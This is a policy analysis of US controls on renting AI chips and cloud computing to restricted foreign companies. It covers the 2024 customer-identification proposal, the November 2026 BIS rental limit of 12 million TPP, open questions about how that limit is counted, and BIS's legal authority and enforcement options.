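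Officials have to adjust the computing threshold as AI training changes. As budgets grow, more developers pass a fixed threshold each year, including some that no longer need special attention. But better training methods also let developers build capable models with less computing power, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Egan and Heim would also let officials raise it if society became better at handling the risks.

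In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model had taken about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. Even if the chips ran at full speed, that is about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold. If DeepSeek had rented those chips, the provider would not have had to do a full check for that run. To require one, officials would have had to lower the threshold before the model appeared, which would have been hard because few people expected such a capable model from so little computing.

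### Why rent out chips instead of selling them?

Egan and Heim argue that the government can control cloud access more precisely than chip sales. Once a chip has left the country, the seller can't take it back or see what the buyer does with it. A cloud provider knows how much computing power each customer uses and can cut off access at any time. It can let a Chinese university rent 50 chips but refuse to rent it 5,000. If 50 chips were exported instead, they could end up in a larger cluster with chips from other buyers.

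Heim and Egan also see a benefit in keeping Chinese customers on American clouds, where US officials can learn who uses a lot of computing power and can threaten to withdraw it. A complete ban would push those customers toward Chinese chips. Heim and Egan therefore wanted to refuse large amounts of computing power only to companies on the Entity List, at least at first. BIS chose a broader control in November 2026, when it limited large rentals by all companies from restricted countries.

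A cloud provider can cut off a customer's access to its chips, but it can't recall a model the customer has already downloaded. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a customer with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could download in about 13 minutes. Cutting off access helps only if the provider becomes suspicious during the training run, though a run of several months gives it a fair chance to notice something wrong.

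The argument also depends on the provider being honest. A data center operator in Johor that wants to serve a forbidden customer controls both the chips and the records. Cloud access is a much better control when the provider is American and within reach of US courts.

### The January 2024 proposal

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed requiring all US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to check their customers. The rule would carry out two executive orders. President Trump signed the first in January 2021 because foreign hackers were renting American servers and moving on before investigators could trace them. President Biden signed the second in October 2023.

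The proposal relied on emergency economic powers instead of the EAR, so it could cover servers that never left the United States. It would have applied to nearly every kind of rented processing, storage or networking, including free trials. However, it would not have covered foreign subsidiaries of American providers, such as one running a data center in Malaysia.

Each provider would have needed a customer identification program, meaning written procedures for identifying its customers. It would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to access the account. It would also have had to identify everyone who owned at least 25% of a corporate customer or had substantial control over it. The provider could have chosen how to verify identities, as long as it formed a "reasonable belief" about each customer's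 true identity.

The program had to explain when the provider would refuse to open an account, or restrict or close one, for a customer it couldn't verify. Providers would have had to keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. Accounts with only American owners were exempt, but the provider had to take reasonable care to confirm a customer's claim to be American.

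Foreign resellers, which buy computing power from an American provider and sell it on, needed the same kind of program. The American provider had to collect information about the reseller's program every year and hand over a copy within ten days if the Commerce Department asked. If the provider knew that a reseller had not fixed a problem, the provider had to end the relationship within 30 days.

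Providers would also have had to report when a foreign customer's order could result in the training of a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. They would have had 15 days, or 30 if the customer had bought through a reseller. The report would have identified the customer and given the estimated number of operations, the dates, the type of chip and the security measures for the model's weights. An American company that paid for a stake in a foreign AI firm with cloud credits would also have had to report if it had reason to believe the firm would use the credits to train such a model.

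Welch and Fist criticized the proposal for not stating a computing threshold for these reports. The proposal mentioned models with "at least tens of billions of parameters" but left the technical conditions to later notices. Providers could not have built a reliable warning system without knowing what to measure.

### Lighter duties for providers that prevent abuse

Under the proposal, a provider that set up an abuse-deterrence program could have applied for an exemption from the customer identification rules. This made the proposal the clearest example of customer-check duties that depend on a provider's own controls.

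The provider had to list warning signs of hacking, detect and respond to them, and update the list as attackers changed their methods. Its board or a senior manager had to approve and oversee the program. The Commerce Department would also have considered how well the provider supervised its resellers, whether it cooperated with criminal investigations, and whether it worked with other companies on ways to spot abuse without sharing private data. The Secretary of Commerce would have consulted the Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments and the Director of National Intelligence before deciding.

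| Duty | Ordinary provider | Provider with an approved program |
|---|---|---|
| Verify foreign customers and their owners | Yes | No |
| Yearly filing | Certification of the identification program | Notice of changes to the abuse-deterrence program |
| Compliance assessments by the Commerce Department | Yes | Apparently not |
| Make foreign resellers check their customers | Yes | Yes, unless the reseller is exempt too |
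| Report large training runs by foreign customers | Yes | Yes |

There is a good reason to offer such a choice, because a hacker can get past an identity check with a stolen passport but will find it harder to attack a hospital's network from a rented server without leaving signs in the traffic. A provider that is good at noticing attacks may therefore protect the public better than one that files copies of passports. The drawback is that if investigators need to know who rented the server after an attack, the exempt provider may have no verified name to give them.

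The exemption makes much more sense for preventing hacking than for monitoring the training of AI models. A Chinese laboratory that rents 5,000 chips to train a model attacks nobody and pays its bills, so it causes no alarm. This is probably why the Commerce Department still required exempt providers to report training. But the reports cover only foreign customers, and an exempt provider would not have had to verify which of its customers were foreign. The department could have fixed this by keeping the identity checks for every customer above a certain size.

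The lighter tier also came with less inspection. Exempt providers would have described their own programs once a year and apparently avoided the department's compliance assessments, even though trusted companies have the best opportunity to cheat. The department could have revoked an exemption at any time without notice, and the proposal did not say what conduct would lead to revocation, so a provider could not have known how to keep its exemption.

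Few small providers would have applied. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Proposed Rulemaking by US Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations* calls the conditions "fairly stringent." The Commerce Department estimated that the main yearly tasks under the ordinary rules would have cost a provider about $10,500 to $82,000. A small company could hardly run a security team for that amount, while the largest providers already had one.

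The high estimate is based on only 1,000 new foreign accounts a year, at 20 minutes and $39 each. A provider that opened 200,000 would pay $7.8 million at the same rate, though it would probably automate most of the work. The exemption would therefore have been worth the most to companies that could easily meet its conditions.

### What became of the rule

BIS asked for comments on many points, including minimum verification standards, by 29 April 2024. The Commerce Department had issued no final rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The revocation removed the mandate for training reports and resellers' checks. Trump's 2021 order, which called for the identification programs and allowed exemptions, remained in force, but no final rule is known to have followed. No provider ever held the exemption, so there is no record of how it would have worked.

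In November 2026, BIS regulated foreign data centers through the chips inside them but apparently left out data centers in the United States. A company from Hangzhou that can't rent a large cluster in Ireland may therefore find it easier to rent one in Texas, unless another rule forbids the deal. The 2024 proposal would not have banned such a rental, but would have required the Texas provider to identify the customer.

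### What happened when banks had to check

Egan and Heim recount that US regulators barely enforced banks' duty to report large cash transactions until 1985 and that few banks complied. That year the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, and reports from other banks rose sharply. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers adapted by spreading their cash across several days or accounts. Congress later made this practice, known as structuring, a crime.

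The best test of identity checks is *Global Shell Games*, a 2012 experiment by the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman. International standards require firms that set up companies to identify their clients. The researchers posed as consultants who wanted an untraceable company and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries.

In 48% of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in tax havens followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Telling firms about the rules made them no more likely to comply, even when the email mentioned penalties. Offering to pay extra made firms much less likely to ask for certified documents.

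The researchers counted only what firms asked for by email, so some might have demanded documents later. Even so, the results are discouraging, because a dishonest customer needs only one careless firm. If 48% of firms don't ask for proper identification, a customer that gets replies from five firms has a 96% chance of finding at least one that doesn't. Cloud providers would have to do far better than this, since even if only one in ten were careless, a customer that tried seven would have a 52% chance of finding a careless one.

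The good results in tax havens probably reflect earlier pressure from other governments, which suggests that enforcement matters more than written standards. The Bank of Boston case also suggests this.

Bank checks are also very expensive relative to the criminal money recovered. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, estimated that financial firms spent $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in the United States in 2022 and $274.1 billion worldwide. The policy researcher Ronald Pol (2020) estimated that authorities recover less than 0.1% of criminal money and that compliance costs more than a hundred times the amount recovered. In a 2018 survey of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, investigators followed up on a median of 4% of suspicious activity reports.

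These figures probably make the checks look worse than they are. Nobody knows how much crime the checks deter, estimates of criminal income are rough, and both LexisNexis and the banks have an interest in showing high costs. But there is little evidence that checks on millions of ordinary customers catch many criminals.

Large AI customers are a much smaller group. If a provider had 200 customers renting thousands of chips each, spending 40 hours a year on each customer would take 8,000 hours, or about four full-time employees. A bank could not spend that much time on each account holder. But a bank sees every payment its customers make, while a cloud provider can't see what its customers compute.

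### Privacy, small providers and foreign clouds

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, told the Commerce Department that the department's proposal would get around the Stored Communications Act (CDT 2024). Under that law, the government needs a subpoena, court order or warrant to obtain certain customer records from a provider. CDT also warned that files of identity data would attract hackers. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, raised a similar concern in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024).

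The department tried to limit the risk by not requiring national identity numbers and by leaving the identity files with the provider, which would have had to protect them and restrict access. CDT's legal objection is stronger against the training reports, because each one would have given the government a customer's payment details and internet addresses without a court order. A shorter report listing only the customer's name, owners, chip-hours and dates would have removed much of that objection, and officials could have sought the rest with a subpoena if something looked wrong.

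AI companies also worry about customer checks because their cloud provider may be a competitor. Welch and Fist ask whether a French laboratory would want an American provider to track what kinds of models it trains. They suggest secure hardware that could confirm facts about a training run without revealing the code or data. A simpler option is for the customer to send the technical details directly to the government, while the provider reports only what it already knows from billing.

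Small providers also objected to the cost. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, had "grave concerns" about harm to a wide range of businesses. The Commerce Department refused to exempt small providers because it believed that leaving them unregulated could let attackers harm the whole network. But it let providers fit their programs to their size, and it let companies that only resell adopt their supplier's program.

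For AI training, the government could safely go further and exempt small providers from Egan and Heim's full checks. A provider with 100 H100s can perform at most about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, or 3% of the 10²⁶ threshold, so it could not host a training run of that size. This reasoning doesn't apply to hacking, because an attacker may need only one server.

Finally, customers might move to foreign clouds. ITIF predicted that the checks would be ineffective and would make American providers less competitive. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology supported the identity checks but wanted BIS to delay the training reports until allies adopted similar rules.

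Egan and Heim shared this concern and recommended diplomacy first, but said the United States could, as a last resort, withhold chips from countries or companies that refused to join. The November 2026 rule uses a version of that power against foreign data centers. A customer trying to avoid checks now gains less by moving from an American provider to one in Frankfurt. It could still move to a Chinese cloud that runs on Huawei chips, but it would then depend on Chinese suppliers, which is the result US controls are meant to produce.

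### A reseller, a shell company and a split order

An American provider rents 3,000 H100s in Texas to a reseller in Jakarta, which serves 40 companies. The provider's records show one customer in good standing. Under the 2024 proposal, the provider would also have had information about how the reseller checks its customers, but not necessarily the names of the 40 companies.

A cloud provider could learn more about who uses its chips through a reseller by requiring a separate account for each of the reseller's customers. The usage records might then show, for example, that one customer was using 2,400 of the reseller's 3,000 chips. The reseller may object that the provider could steal its customers, so the accounts could carry code numbers, with an independent auditor holding the names. If the customers resell in turn, the provider has no contract with the final user and would have to rely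 on the reseller to enforce the same conditions.

Suppose a new company in Singapore asks a cloud provider for 4,000 H100s for 90 days, for drug discovery. Its director has a genuine passport but is paid to lend his name. Five shareholders own 20% each, so none reaches the 25% threshold that would make them an owner under the test. The provider has to use the other part of the test, which is control, and ask who decides how the company spends its money.

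The order would cost about $22 million at $2.50 per chip-hour, and the provider should ask where the money comes from. It should also talk to the scientists who will use the chips, because a front company can hire a director more easily than a team of chemists. But the order allows at most 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a third of the 10²⁶ threshold, so Egan and Heim's full check would not apply. A provider exempt under the 2024 proposal might not have asked about the customer's owners either. The best rule for this customer would combine the proposal's identity checks with a lower threshold for closer questioning.

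The owners of a company formed in Delaware could be harder to identify. Egan and Heim expected a new federal register of company owners to help, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting to it.

If a laboratory needs 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and divides the work equally among three providers, each sees only 40% of the threshold, which is too little to trigger the first warning. Egan and Heim thought this would be difficult because training needs one large, closely connected cluster. But they also estimated that developing a model can take two to four times as much computing in total as the final run, and a laboratory can easily spread its experiments over several clouds. Distributed training has also improved. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters using machines on three continents.

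Heim and Egan propose that providers compare their customers using private set intersection, a method that scrambles two lists so that each side learns only which names appear on both. The method would also ease the antitrust problem of competitors sharing customer lists. They would apply it to customers near the threshold, which would miss this laboratory because it is not near the threshold at any provider. To catch a customer that splits its work evenly among five providers, the comparison has to include everyone above 20% of the threshold.

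Matching names will fail if the laboratory uses three shell companies. Providers would also have to compare owners and payment accounts, but those would differ too if the companies were well disguised. Heim and Egan also suggest that providers tell the government every six months how much computing power they supply to each region. A sudden rise in medium-sized orders from one country would give investigators a reason to look, though it would not identify the laboratory.

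## The November 2026 limit on renting computing power to restricted companies

The Commerce Department never finished its rule on customer checks by American cloud providers. In November 2026 it instead used the export rules for chips to limit restricted companies' access to rented computing power. Until then, a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced chips could usually rent them in another country. National Law Review links demand for these rentals to the sudden appearance of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the ten largest importers of the most advanced American AI chips.

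Section 744.24 of the EAR limits the rental of computing power to restricted companies, meaning those whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a restricted country. A company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips, or servers containing them, if it knows they will go to a foreign data center that provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP "to or for" restricted companies. Section 744.24 also requires sellers to collect a data center's customer checks.

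No license exception applies, and BIS decides license applications case by case. The limit is the same for a German operator, a Brazilian one and an American company's data center in Ireland. A good compliance record doesn't raise the limit, although BIS could consider the record when it reviews an application.

BIS can put a suspicious operator under tighter rules without changing the limit for everyone. It does this by informing the company that it needs a license for specified items because of an unacceptable risk that they will end up in a forbidden data center use. BIS can give a reliable operator a higher standing limit only by granting a license.

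### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

A data center needs a license to rent a Chinese company chips with a combined TPP of more than 12 million. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the data center can rent out 757 of them without a license (11,984,824 in total) but not 758 (12,000,656). The table uses the TPP figures that National Law Review gives for other common hardware. A GB200 or GB300 rack is a cabinet of 72 Nvidia processors wired to work as one machine.

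| Hardware | TPP per unit | Most units within the limit | Units that cross it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 573 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 222 | 223 |
| GB200 rack | 2,592,000 | 4 | 5 |
| GB300 rack | 3,888,000 | 3 | 4 |

Hardware comes in fixed units, so the practical limit is often lower. A data center that rents out whole GB200 racks has to stop at four, or 10.4 million TPP. One that rents out servers with eight H100s each has to stop at 94, or 752 chips.

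The limit applies to how much computing power a customer can use at one time, regardless of how long the customer uses it. A Chinese company that rents 2,000 H100s for a weekend exceeds the limit, but one that rents 757 for a year does not, even though it gets about 69 times as many chip-hours.

Those 757 chips provide 6.6 million chip-hours a year, more than twice the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported for the final training run of its V3 model. A customer just under the limit could do a similar run in about five months, though it would need more time for the experiments beforehand. The same customer would need more than four years at full speed to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. The limit is low enough to keep a restricted company from training the largest models at a single site, but it only slows the training of smaller ones.

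### Linked sites and split orders

BIS adds up the computing power that an operator provides at one data center or across "linked data centers." According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, these are sites whose physical or digital network connections let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. An operator therefore can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's chips between two linked sites.

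Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s at an operator's site in Norway and another 700 at the same operator's site in Spain. Each site provides 11.1 million TPP. If the sites aren't linked, section 744.24 requires no license for either, even though the customer gets 22.2 million TPP, almost twice the limit. If the sites are linked, the operator needs a license.

It may be hard to tell whether sites are linked. A cloud company often manages all its sites with the same software, which may be able to move a customer's work from one to another. It is unclear whether the company has to do this for the sites to count as linked, or whether being able to is enough. Law firms also summarize the definition differently. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer joins the three functions with "and," while Katten joins them with "or." If Katten's version is right, two sites that only keep backup copies of each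 other's data might count as linked. But the firms agree that the sites must work as a unified whole, which suggests that backups alone are not enough.

The customer could also connect the sites itself by running training software that passes results between Norway and Spain over the internet, and the operator might not know. BIS hasn't explained whether a link that only the customer controls counts.

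The limit per site restricts the training of large models much more than the running of finished ones. Training normally requires fast connections between the chips, so sites that can train a large model together are probably linked. This is a decent argument for counting unlinked sites separately, although distributed training is improving. But running a finished model needs little communication between sites. A Chinese company could serve its users from ten unlinked sites with 757 H100s each, a total of 7,570, and no site would need a license under section 744.24. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it wants to prevent both the training and the running of advanced models that could support military and intelligence work.

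The gap is larger if the ten sites belong to ten operators, because none of them has to know about the others. BIS could close the gap by adding up each customer's rentals worldwide, but operators would have to rely on the customer to report what it rents elsewhere. The Diffusion Rule's low-volume exception had the same problem with sellers.

### Several customers at one site

It is also unclear whether BIS adds together the computing power rented by different restricted companies. Two unrelated Chinese companies that each rent 400 H100s at the same data center use a total of 12.7 million TPP. Katten reads the limit as applying to each company and advises operators to track capacity by customer group. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers the question unresolved.

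The wording seems to favor adding restricted customers' computing power together, since it refers to access for "companies" in the plural. BIS would also have a practical reason to count it this way, because a Chinese group could otherwise rent through several companies with no common parent on paper. The drawback is that a large data center could use up the whole limit on a dozen small Chinese customers, none of which could train an advanced model. Until BIS answers, an operator that wants to be safe has to keep the combined total for all its restricted customers under 757 H100s.

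An operator also has to decide what "access" means for customers whose use changes from hour to hour. A customer that normally uses 200 chips but can call up 1,000 under its contract arguably has access to 1,000. The simplest solution is a hard cap in the operator's software.

### Service through an intermediary

The limit covers computing power provided "for" restricted companies as well as to them, so it can apply when the direct customer is not a restricted company. In its explanation of the rule, BIS said the limit would apply if the customer is training models for a restricted company, taking part in such training, or providing models to a restricted company.

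Training is the clearest case, because the restricted company gets the benefit of all the chips, much as if it had rented them itself.

Customers that provide models are a far broader case. Suppose a French laboratory rents 5,000 H100s in Norway, trains its own model for customers everywhere and sells access to a restricted company, such as a carmaker in Shanghai. If BIS counted all 5,000 chips, that one sale would put the Norwegian data center over the limit. If it counted only the chips that answer the carmaker's requests, the number would probably be tiny. The second reading fits the purpose of the rule much better, because the carmaker can use only a small part of the laboratory's computing power. A laboratory that publishes its model for free is an even harder case, since it can't control who downloads it.

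BIS describes the three cases in the explanation it published with the rule, while the regulation itself contains only the phrase "to or for." An operator could argue for a narrower meaning, but its suppliers may not want to risk relying on it.

### A later change of use

Most of a data center's customers sign up after its chips arrive. Because BIS treats a change to a forbidden use as an in-country transfer, an operator needs its own license before its rentals to restricted customers exceed the limit. The rule applies to anyone who holds the chips, including a company that bought them secondhand and had no part in the original export.

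Suppose a Norwegian operator has owned 2,000 H100s since 2025, and in March 2027 a company in Hangzhou asks to rent 800 of them. The operator needs a license before it starts the service. If the Hangzhou company instead rents 700 first and later asks for 100 more, the operator needs the license before it adds the 58th extra chip.

An operator can also exceed the limit without changing the service it provides. If a Frankfurt company that rents 900 H100s is sold to a parent in Shenzhen, the operator is providing 14.2 million TPP to a restricted company from the day of the sale. The wording appears to cover this, but the operator may not learn of the sale for months. It should require customers to report a change of owner in advance, and keep the right to reduce their capacity immediately.

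Suppliers that ship chips without a license must warn operators of the rule in writing and keep a record of the notice, so operators will find it hard to claim they didn't know about it, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

### Ninety days for existing services

BIS did not exempt existing contracts. To continue, a data center that was providing a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies before the rule appeared must obtain a license within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions.

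Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the operator must have the license by the November 2026 deadline, not just have applied for one. Several departments may review an application, and when BIS plans to refuse one, the applicant has only 20 days to respond. An operator that needs a few weeks to work out who owns its customers could run out of time even if it has nothing to hide.

BIS didn't define "significant volume" for this purpose. WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12 million limit. If so, an operator could avoid needing a license by reducing its restricted customers to 757 H100s before the deadline, though those customers may have paid for more.

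It is less clear what such an operator would be licensed to do. Its chips are already in place and it isn't changing their use, so there may be no export, reexport or transfer. WilmerHale notes that BIS has not identified the prohibition that the license would lift. The threat of "future export restrictions" may reflect this weakness. BIS can deny a company new chips without proving that it broke any rule with its old ones, and a data center that can't replace or add chips will soon lose customers.

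BIS guidance from May 2026 let data centers acting in good faith keep using chips they already had. Baker McKenzie's *BIS clarifies that license requirements for advanced computing items* notes that BIS left the term "bona fide operators" undefined and granted the relief only "until further notice." BIS has not clearly said whether the November rule counts as that notice. An operator that relied on the guidance would be unwise to assume it also covers large rentals to restricted companies.

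### Recommender systems

BIS's one exception lets restricted companies use any amount of computing power for a "commercial recommender system," an AI tool that ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content to users. Online shops use these systems to choose which goods to show, and social networks use them to order posts. BIS considers them less dangerous to national security than other uses of AI.

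To qualify for the exception, the tool must be designed and used only for this purpose, and the data center may not provide the computing power for anything else. According to Legal 500, a system does not qualify if it can generate new text, images, audio, video or software, or if it incorporates a model that can. Whoever relies on the exception must send BIS a report that names the restricted company, states the aggregate TPP and lists the customer checks performed.

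For example, a data center in Singapore could, without a license, rent 5,000 H100s to a Chinese online shop for ranking products. If the shop also used the chips to write product descriptions, the data center would need a license. It might also need one if the ranking system used a language model to read customer reviews, even if customers never saw any text the model wrote. Recommender systems increasingly include such models, so the exception may become less useful each year.

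The customer's stated use is also hard to verify, since cloud providers usually can't see what a customer computes. A restricted company could rent a large cluster, claiming it is for recommendations, and train a chatbot on it. The report would give investigators a record of the claim afterward, but it wouldn't show that the claim was false. When an order is far larger than the customer's shop would need, BIS could ask for more evidence, such as an independent auditor's regular tests of the software running on the cluster.

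Katten has found an apparent contradiction between the regulation and BIS's explanation of it. BIS wrote that operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a license, which would make the exception almost worthless. The regulation has no such time limit, and courts normally follow a regulation over the explanation published with it. Katten still advises companies to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it.

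### More than half of a small data center

In the same rule, BIS announced how it reads section 744.23, the 2023 license requirement for advanced chips that are "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country. Many companies understood the quoted phrase to refer to the buyer or the final recipient of the chips.

According to Holland & Knight, BIS now says that the requirement "is not, and has never been limited only to" such recipients. It also applies if a restricted company bought the chips directly or indirectly, or is the data center's "exclusive or primary" remote user, which BIS defines as using more than 50% of the data center's total computing power.

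The older section has no minimum size. If a Chinese company rents 60 of a data center's 100 H100s, it is the primary user, even though it has less than 8% of the computing power that section 744.24 allows. The table shows how the two sections apply to a foreign site that rents H100s to one Chinese company.

| H100s at the site | Rented to the Chinese company | Over 12 million TPP (section 744.24)? | Over half of the site (section 744.23, as BIS reads it)? |
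|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | 700 | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 700 | No | No |
| 2,000 | 900 | Yes | No |
| 1,000 | 800 | Yes | Yes |

The customer with 700 H100s in Norway and 700 in Spain may therefore have a problem after all if either site has fewer than 1,400 H100s, because 700 would be more than half of them.

The older section is probably harsher than section 744.24. BIS reviews applications under section 744.24 case by case, but Katten notes that direct sales to companies from restricted countries still face a presumption of denial, with a narrow exception for some less powerful chips going to China or Macau. If BIS applies the same presumption to a majority user, a small data center that depends on one Chinese customer will find it harder to get a license than a large one that rents thousands of chips to several Chinese customers. The recommender exception may not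 help the small data center, since BIS wrote it for section 744.24.

The word "exclusive" could cause problems for new data centers. If a site with 1,000 H100s has only one customer so far, a Chinese company that uses 300 of them, that company is the only remote user even though the other 700 chips are idle. BIS hasn't said whether it would count this as exclusive use.

### Does BIS have the authority?

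The rule is on its safest legal ground where it applies to sellers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and BIS has long barred exports of American goods for certain uses, such as building missiles. If a Texas company ships 1,000 H100s to a data center that will rent them all to a company in Hangzhou, the shipment is an export, and BIS can make permission depend on how the chips will be used.

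The claim that a data center makes a transfer when it takes on a restricted customer is more open to challenge. The 2018 act defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country. BIS can argue that chips have a new end use when they start training a Chinese company's model. Opponents can reply that the chips keep the same owner and do the same kind of calculations, so only the service contract is new. If a new customer counts as a new end use, BIS could regulate many services that foreign companies provide with American machines. BIS's reading fits the words of the act reasonably well, but courts have not tested it on cloud services.

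BIS's earlier advice that computing services are outside the EAR makes the claim harder to defend. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, traces that advice to a January 2009 opinion on grid and cloud computing, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. Wiley concludes that the November rule narrows this position considerably but does not entirely overturn it.

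The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that a renter of computing power receives no export. That advice can be consistent with the new rule for chip sellers, because it leaves open whether BIS can stop chips from going to a data center because of whom the data center will serve. The two are much harder to reconcile for a data center that already has its chips, since it now needs a license to start a service that BIS used to treat as outside the Export Administration Regulations. An agency may change its position if it explains why. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls," which supports the policy better than it supports the agency's legal power to adopt it.

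The most doubtful claim is that section 744.23 has covered majority users since 2023. BIS can point to the word "for," which is broader than "to." *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, its October 2024 rule on data centers, also described some of BIS's controls as applying to end uses "conducted on behalf of" companies from restricted countries, which shows that BIS was already thinking beyond the company that receives the goods. But that sentence concerned certain specified end uses and did not mention renting computing power.

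There is more evidence against the new reading. BIS had not withdrawn its advice on computing services. In late 2023, just after it wrote the section, it was collecting comments on how to deal with restricted companies that rent chips, including one from Heim and Egan. That would have been an odd question if the largest rentals were already illegal. The 50% figure appears in the 2026 explanation but not in the section. National Law Review calls the new reading retroactive and says it will surprise many companies in China and Southeast Asia.

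BIS's reading is most convincing for a data center built for one Chinese customer, because the chips were in effect bought for that customer. It is weakest when a customer's share rises from 49% to 51% in a busy month. American courts also generally don't let an agency punish a company that had no fair warning of what the law required. BIS still encourages companies that broke the requirement, as it now reads it, to report themselves.

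Finally, critics cite the Remote Access Security Act as evidence that BIS lacks the authority under current law to control foreigners' remote access to American technology, including AI chips in the cloud. The bill would grant that authority. The House passed it in January 2026, but it has not become law. WilmerHale notes that BIS had pushed for the bill, apparently because it believed it needed a change in the law to have this power.

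One answer is that agencies often ask for clearer powers so that they don't have to defend their existing ones in court. Courts also tend to give little weight to a bill that Congress didn't pass. The bill would have gone further than the rule, because it covered access itself, without requiring an export or a transfer. Its failure therefore does little to weaken the legal case for the limits on sellers. It does more to weaken the case for the duties of data centers that already hold their chips, because a transfer is hardest to find there.

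A lawsuit may not come soon. The 2018 act exempts BIS's decisions from the usual court review of agency rules, so a company might have to wait until BIS penalized it and then raise the question in its defense. Few data center operators will want to do that when they need BIS's permission, or at least its goodwill, to get their next chips.

### Reactions, and what has changed since

Before BIS published the rule, Nvidia told data center operators in November that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. This policy would keep most operators clear of section 744.23, and it is stricter than BIS's reading because it counts all Chinese customers together. But operators that follow it could still exceed the 12 million limit. An operator with 10,000 H100s could rent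 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, more than six times what section 744.24 allows without a license.

Morrison Foerster writes that parts of the rule were not generally anticipated and will have major implications for many industries. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects the rule to affect customers and investors as well as data centers, and mentions recent comments by President Trump about possible restrictions on data centers that American companies operate abroad. It's unclear whether those comments will lead to a policy, but such restrictions would add to the pressure on American cloud companies, which are not exempt from the limit.

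The trade minister of Malaysia, one of the affected countries, said in November that data centers there will have to report their AI processor imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These reports would help officials notice when chips go missing, but they wouldn't identify who rents the remaining ones, which is the information BIS wants. Malaysia has a strong reason to cooperate because the Commerce Department has threatened countries that tolerate evasion.

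China has reasons both to oppose the limit on renting and to accept it. Its AI companies lose a legal source of advanced chips, and Beijing can use its rare earth minerals to bargain. The truce under which BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule expires on 10 January 2027, five weeks before data centers need their licenses, so Washington and Beijing could easily end up discussing both rules together. But Beijing has held back purchases of Nvidia's H200, partly over security, and the limit gives Chinese companies another reason to use Huawei's chips.

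The Treasury Department and National Security Council wrote the rule that BIS (2026) announced, and in Washington their authorship has attracted almost as much attention as the rule's contents. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." This matters to companies because the officials who must interpret the rule and grant the licenses did not draft it.

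No official guidance on the open questions is known to have appeared since 19 November, and law firms still described several as unsettled at the end of that month. BIS is taking comments until 18 January, a federal holiday, according to Legal 500, or until 19 January, according to other firms. Either date is about a month before the 90 days run out, so most data centers with large Chinese customers will have to apply for a license or reduce service to those customers before BIS responds to the comments.

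## How violations and self-disclosure change a company's treatment

A data center that keeps renting large amounts of computing power to restricted companies without a license after 17 February 2027 may face "future export restrictions." BIS has several ways to restrict a single company, whether to punish a violation or to respond to a risk, even if the company has broken no rule.

### What BIS can do to one company

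BIS's Office of Export Enforcement (OEE) investigates suspected violations. The agency's penalty guidelines, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766*, explain how OEE chooses a response. The table also includes the "is informed" letter and the Entity List, which don't require a violation.

| Measure | Who decides | What it does | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning letter | OEE | Urges compliance and goes on the company's record | Closes the matter unless new facts emerge |
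| "Is informed" letter | BIS | Requires a license for items that need none from other sellers | BIS withdraws or replaces it |
| Civil penalty | The Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement in a settlement; the Under Secretary after a contested case | Costs the company money | Payment |
| Denial order | The same officials | Bars the company from trade in items under the EAR | A date set in the order |
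| Suspended denial order | The Assistant Secretary, in a settlement | Takes effect only if the company breaks the settlement | The end of the probation period |
| Entity List | A committee of several departments | Requires suppliers to get licenses, which BIS usually refuses | A unanimous vote to remove the company |

OEE counts earlier warning letters when it sets a later penalty, even though a warning letter doesn't formally decide whether the company broke a rule. It may therefore treat a company more harshly because of an unproven violation.

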